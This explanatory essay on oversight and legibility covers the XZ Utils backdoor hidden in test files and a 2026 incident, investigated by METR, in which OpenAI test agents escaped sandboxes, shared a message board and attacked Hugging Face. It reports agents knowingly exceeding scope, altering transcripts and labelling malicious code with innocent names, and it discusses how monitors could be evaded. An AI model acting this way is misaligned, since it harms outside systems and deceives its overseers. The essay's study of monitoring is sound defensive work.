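Even an exact match leaves the agent some freedom. It could train the model many times and submit the version it preferred, or choose the random numbers that start the training, which was all that Goldwasser and colleagues' hidden backdoor needed. The retailer avoids both problems if it instead installs a copy trained with its own random numbers. That copy won't match the agent's file, but it only needs to forecast about as well.

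## Incidents: unreadable files, unread transcripts and invented jargon

The XZ Utils backdoor, discovered in 2024, was mostly hidden in unreadable files. Two years later, OpenAI's agents explained their plans in words that people could have read, then broke into another company's computers. The agents also developed a shorthand that puzzled the investigators.

### A backdoor among the test files

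Many Linux systems use XZ Utils for compression, and anyone can inspect its source code and change history. In February and March 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor that could have given an intruder access to some computers that accept remote logins.

Most of the harmful code was in the public source, disguised as compressed files for testing the software. A smaller part, which activated the rest, appeared only in the releases, the packages that Linux distributions download and build. Writing as Larhzu (2024) in *xz backdoor*, Lasse Collin, the project's other maintainer, explained that the test files were harmless without this smaller part. If a volunteer had read the public source carefully, the only parts of the backdoor they would have seen were inert files that looked like test archives.

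A rule against files that reviewers can't read would have excluded them. But the project had a good reason to keep such files. A decompression program has to cope with damaged files, so its developers need damaged files to test it. One file in the collection ends with four bytes of padding, which the format allows, and another ends with five, which it doesn't. XZ Utils' guide to the collection, *.xz, .lzma, and .lz Test Files*, explains that the developers made many of the files by hand, byte by byte, so there is no better "source code" than the files themselves. By Debian's usual definition, such a file is its own source. A malicious file with a plausible description could pass as a handmade test file.

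Checking that the software's tests use each file wouldn't have helped much either. Andres Freund, the programmer who discovered the backdoor, wrote that no test in the first affected version used the harmful files. But Collin points out, in a review of the changes on the project's site Tukaani, that the test script automatically tries every file in the folder.

A stricter rule would require a recipe for generating every test file. The guide to a recent version describes more than 90 files and gives full instructions for recreating two of them. At half an hour each, writing the remaining recipes would take about 45 hours, which is a lot for volunteers but not impossible.

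In *A backdoor in xz*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, a reader called himi (2024) proposed describing the test files in a human-readable language and generating them from the descriptions. This would be difficult for some files. Another reader had suggested that some corrupted files might come from users whose software had misbehaved. Nobody designed the damage in such a file, so its description might be little more than a list of its bytes. A description can also conceal something if it contains a long, unexplained list of numbers. Reviewers could require random-looking data to come from a standard generator with a simple starting value, which leaves the author little room to hide anything.

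After the incident, the project partly adopted such a rule. XZ Utils (2024) said in the notes for its cleaned-up release that it had dropped two tests from 2009, which "weren't great anyway", because their input files were hard to reproduce, and had added the instructions for recreating two others. Collin also prepared the software to test its handling of programs for RISC-V processors, if someone supplied "proper files along with a generator program". The guide to version 5.8.2 still lists no such files.

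### A cheaper check, and half a second's delay

Reviewers could have stopped this backdoor without understanding the test files. The code that activated it was in a modified copy of a standard build file, and comparing that copy with the published original would have exposed the change. Mozilla's reviewers can already check standard libraries in browser extensions this way.

Comparing the whole release with the public source would have been less conclusive, because releases legitimately contain files that tools generate during packaging. Reviewers would have needed to know which differences to expect. The project has since removed some generated documentation from its releases, so there are fewer differences to explain.

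An attacker who expected either comparison could have hidden the activating part elsewhere. Jia Tan also sabotaged a security feature by putting one stray punctuation mark in an ordinary text file in the public source. Anyone could have read that line, but the sabotage still got into a release.

Freund (2024) found the backdoor because it slowed remote logins on a development version of Debian. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, he reported that the logins were using a lot of processor time, that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and that a memory-checking tool was giving errors. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, traced the delay to XZ Utils and published the finding on March 29, before most Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions.

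Readable source was more useful once people knew there was a problem. Collin reviewed the changes since December 2022 and judged most of them harmless. The first complete version of his review appeared two months after Freund's report. A project that reviewed every change this thoroughly before each release would publish new versions much less often.

### Reasoning that nobody read in time

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them without some of the safeguards in its products, in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Many got around both restrictions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models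 and datasets. Most seemed to be looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

The agents often stated their reasoning explicitly, so a monitor could have seen the problem without having to decode anything. One agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

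People had also seen some of the agents' earlier activity. OpenAI describes the sequence in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to the test and its message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
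| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them. Responders found the message board on June 27 and knew which test was involved, but OpenAI acknowledges that its incident-response leaders did not grasp the board's significance in early July. Legible evidence had therefore reached people who could have intervened.

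The agents' chains of thought received less attention. OpenAI's monitoring of them had focused mainly on internal coding rather than research workloads such as this test. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team "more than a day before" the break-in if it had been running.

That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing, but the judgement was made afterwards, about a monitor that OpenAI expanded in response to the incident. The report also doesn't give the number of false alarms the monitor would have raised in the preceding weeks. And an alert prevents an attack only if someone responds to it. Under OpenAI's new rules, teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule might have changed the outcome of the June alert.

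A ban on unreadable artifacts would have been less useful, because nobody had intended the message board to exist. A monitor that inspected only official deliveries would never have received the messages. The monitor would also have needed to cover the agents' reasoning and everything they wrote to shared services.

### What the investigators could read

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits. Few outside investigators have had such a detailed record of AI agents' behaviour, but much of it was hard to use.

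| Record | Amount | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | About 63,000, excluding files | Dense shorthand; agents also communicated elsewhere |
| Shared files | 5,855 identified | METR decoded 4,489 and inspected far fewer |
| Transcripts with full reasoning | About 1,300 | Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity |

METR could decode 77 percent of the files. Most were compressed archives, and 23 percent of those were damaged or incomplete, compared with 2 percent of Python files. Deployers might therefore make investigations easier by requiring agents to share plain source files, although these figures don't show that compression caused the damage.

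To test whether the transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 messages at random, searched for the point where an agent wrote each one, and found 93. From this and other evidence, METR estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, though the only alterations METR found were small, obvious tests.

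The amount of text was a bigger obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, someone reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 144,000 hours, or roughly 70 years of full-time work, to read them all, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious contribution to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. METR thought a careful person with enough time, which nobody had, would have avoided most of these errors.

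GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5 percent of the agents involved. A commenter on the LessWrong page for the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, argued that this method "would fail catastrophically" if the models really were scheming together. METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had lied, though it noticed no specific case. The objection is strongest for claims that depend on the model's judgement, such as how often agents tried to deceive people. It matters less for file counts and quotations that the investigators read themselves.

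The public can read much less than the investigators could. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed METR to publish only 30 of them verbatim. METR paraphrased others. OpenAI's own report contains almost no direct quotations from the reasoning, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains. Even when a company and the investigators it invites can read a record, outsiders may have to trust their summaries.

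### Shorthand without secrecy

The messages on the board had a character limit, and agents packed them with abbreviations joined by underscores. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer in a way they thought would disqualify it. An agent that risked its own run for the group might face "permadeath". The investigators worked out these terms from context but could not tell what one agent meant by "bind forge".

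They also misread the word PHASEONE, which appeared throughout the messages, as a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, more than two weeks after they began, they learned that it was an agent's name. Other agents often seemed to understand very short messages immediately. METR suggests that this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, and so shared much of the context.

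Agents in simulated societies run by the company Emergence likewise developed shared shorthand that outside readers found hard to follow.

The message board looks more like the unintended drift that Reid and colleagues described than like deliberate hiding. Abbreviations saved space, and agents that didn't understand a message asked for more information. The agents also discussed the same plans more openly in their reasoning.

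That openness is weaker evidence than it appears, because some agents seemed to assume that the automatic scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. In its searches, METR found that agents often thought about evading automated security checks but rarely about evading people. Those searches relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they have the weaknesses described above.

When agents did try to mislead people, they used ordinary English. One labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code "isolated diagnostics", and another described a harmful file as a "standalone metadata test". A legibility rule would have flagged the message board's jargon but accepted both labels. To catch the deception, a monitor would have had to compare each label with what the change or file actually did.

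A deployer such as the retailer could require its agents to keep a glossary of their jargon. It could also periodically ask a monitor that hasn't seen the agents' earlier messages to explain a sample of new ones. If the monitor couldn't explain them, the agents would have to write more fully. This would make messages longer, and an agent trying to deceive the monitor could still put a false definition in the glossary.

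### How far single cases go

These incidents show that a backdoor can be published inside the test files of a project that anyone can inspect, and that a company can have a readable account of its agents' misconduct that nobody reads in time.

These incidents are a poor guide to how often such failures happen, because we hear only about the ones that someone noticed. If the XZ backdoor had added no delay, Freund might not have looked for it. In the Hugging Face case, the 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in these tests. Those figures are also hard to apply to agents doing ordinary work, such as forecasting sales, because the test conditions were unusual. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's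 product software and instructions made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

One incident also can't establish whether a legibility rule would have been worth adopting, because that depends on what the rule does on the many days when nothing is wrong. Suppose OpenAI ran 20,000 research agents a day and its monitor wrongly raised a severe alert for one agent in every thousand. Staff would receive 20 false alerts a day and, at 30 minutes each, spend ten hours investigating them. They would also have to pause any experiment they couldn't clear in time. To estimate the real number of false alerts, OpenAI could run its current monitor on old transcripts from ordinary weeks and publish how many alerts it raises.
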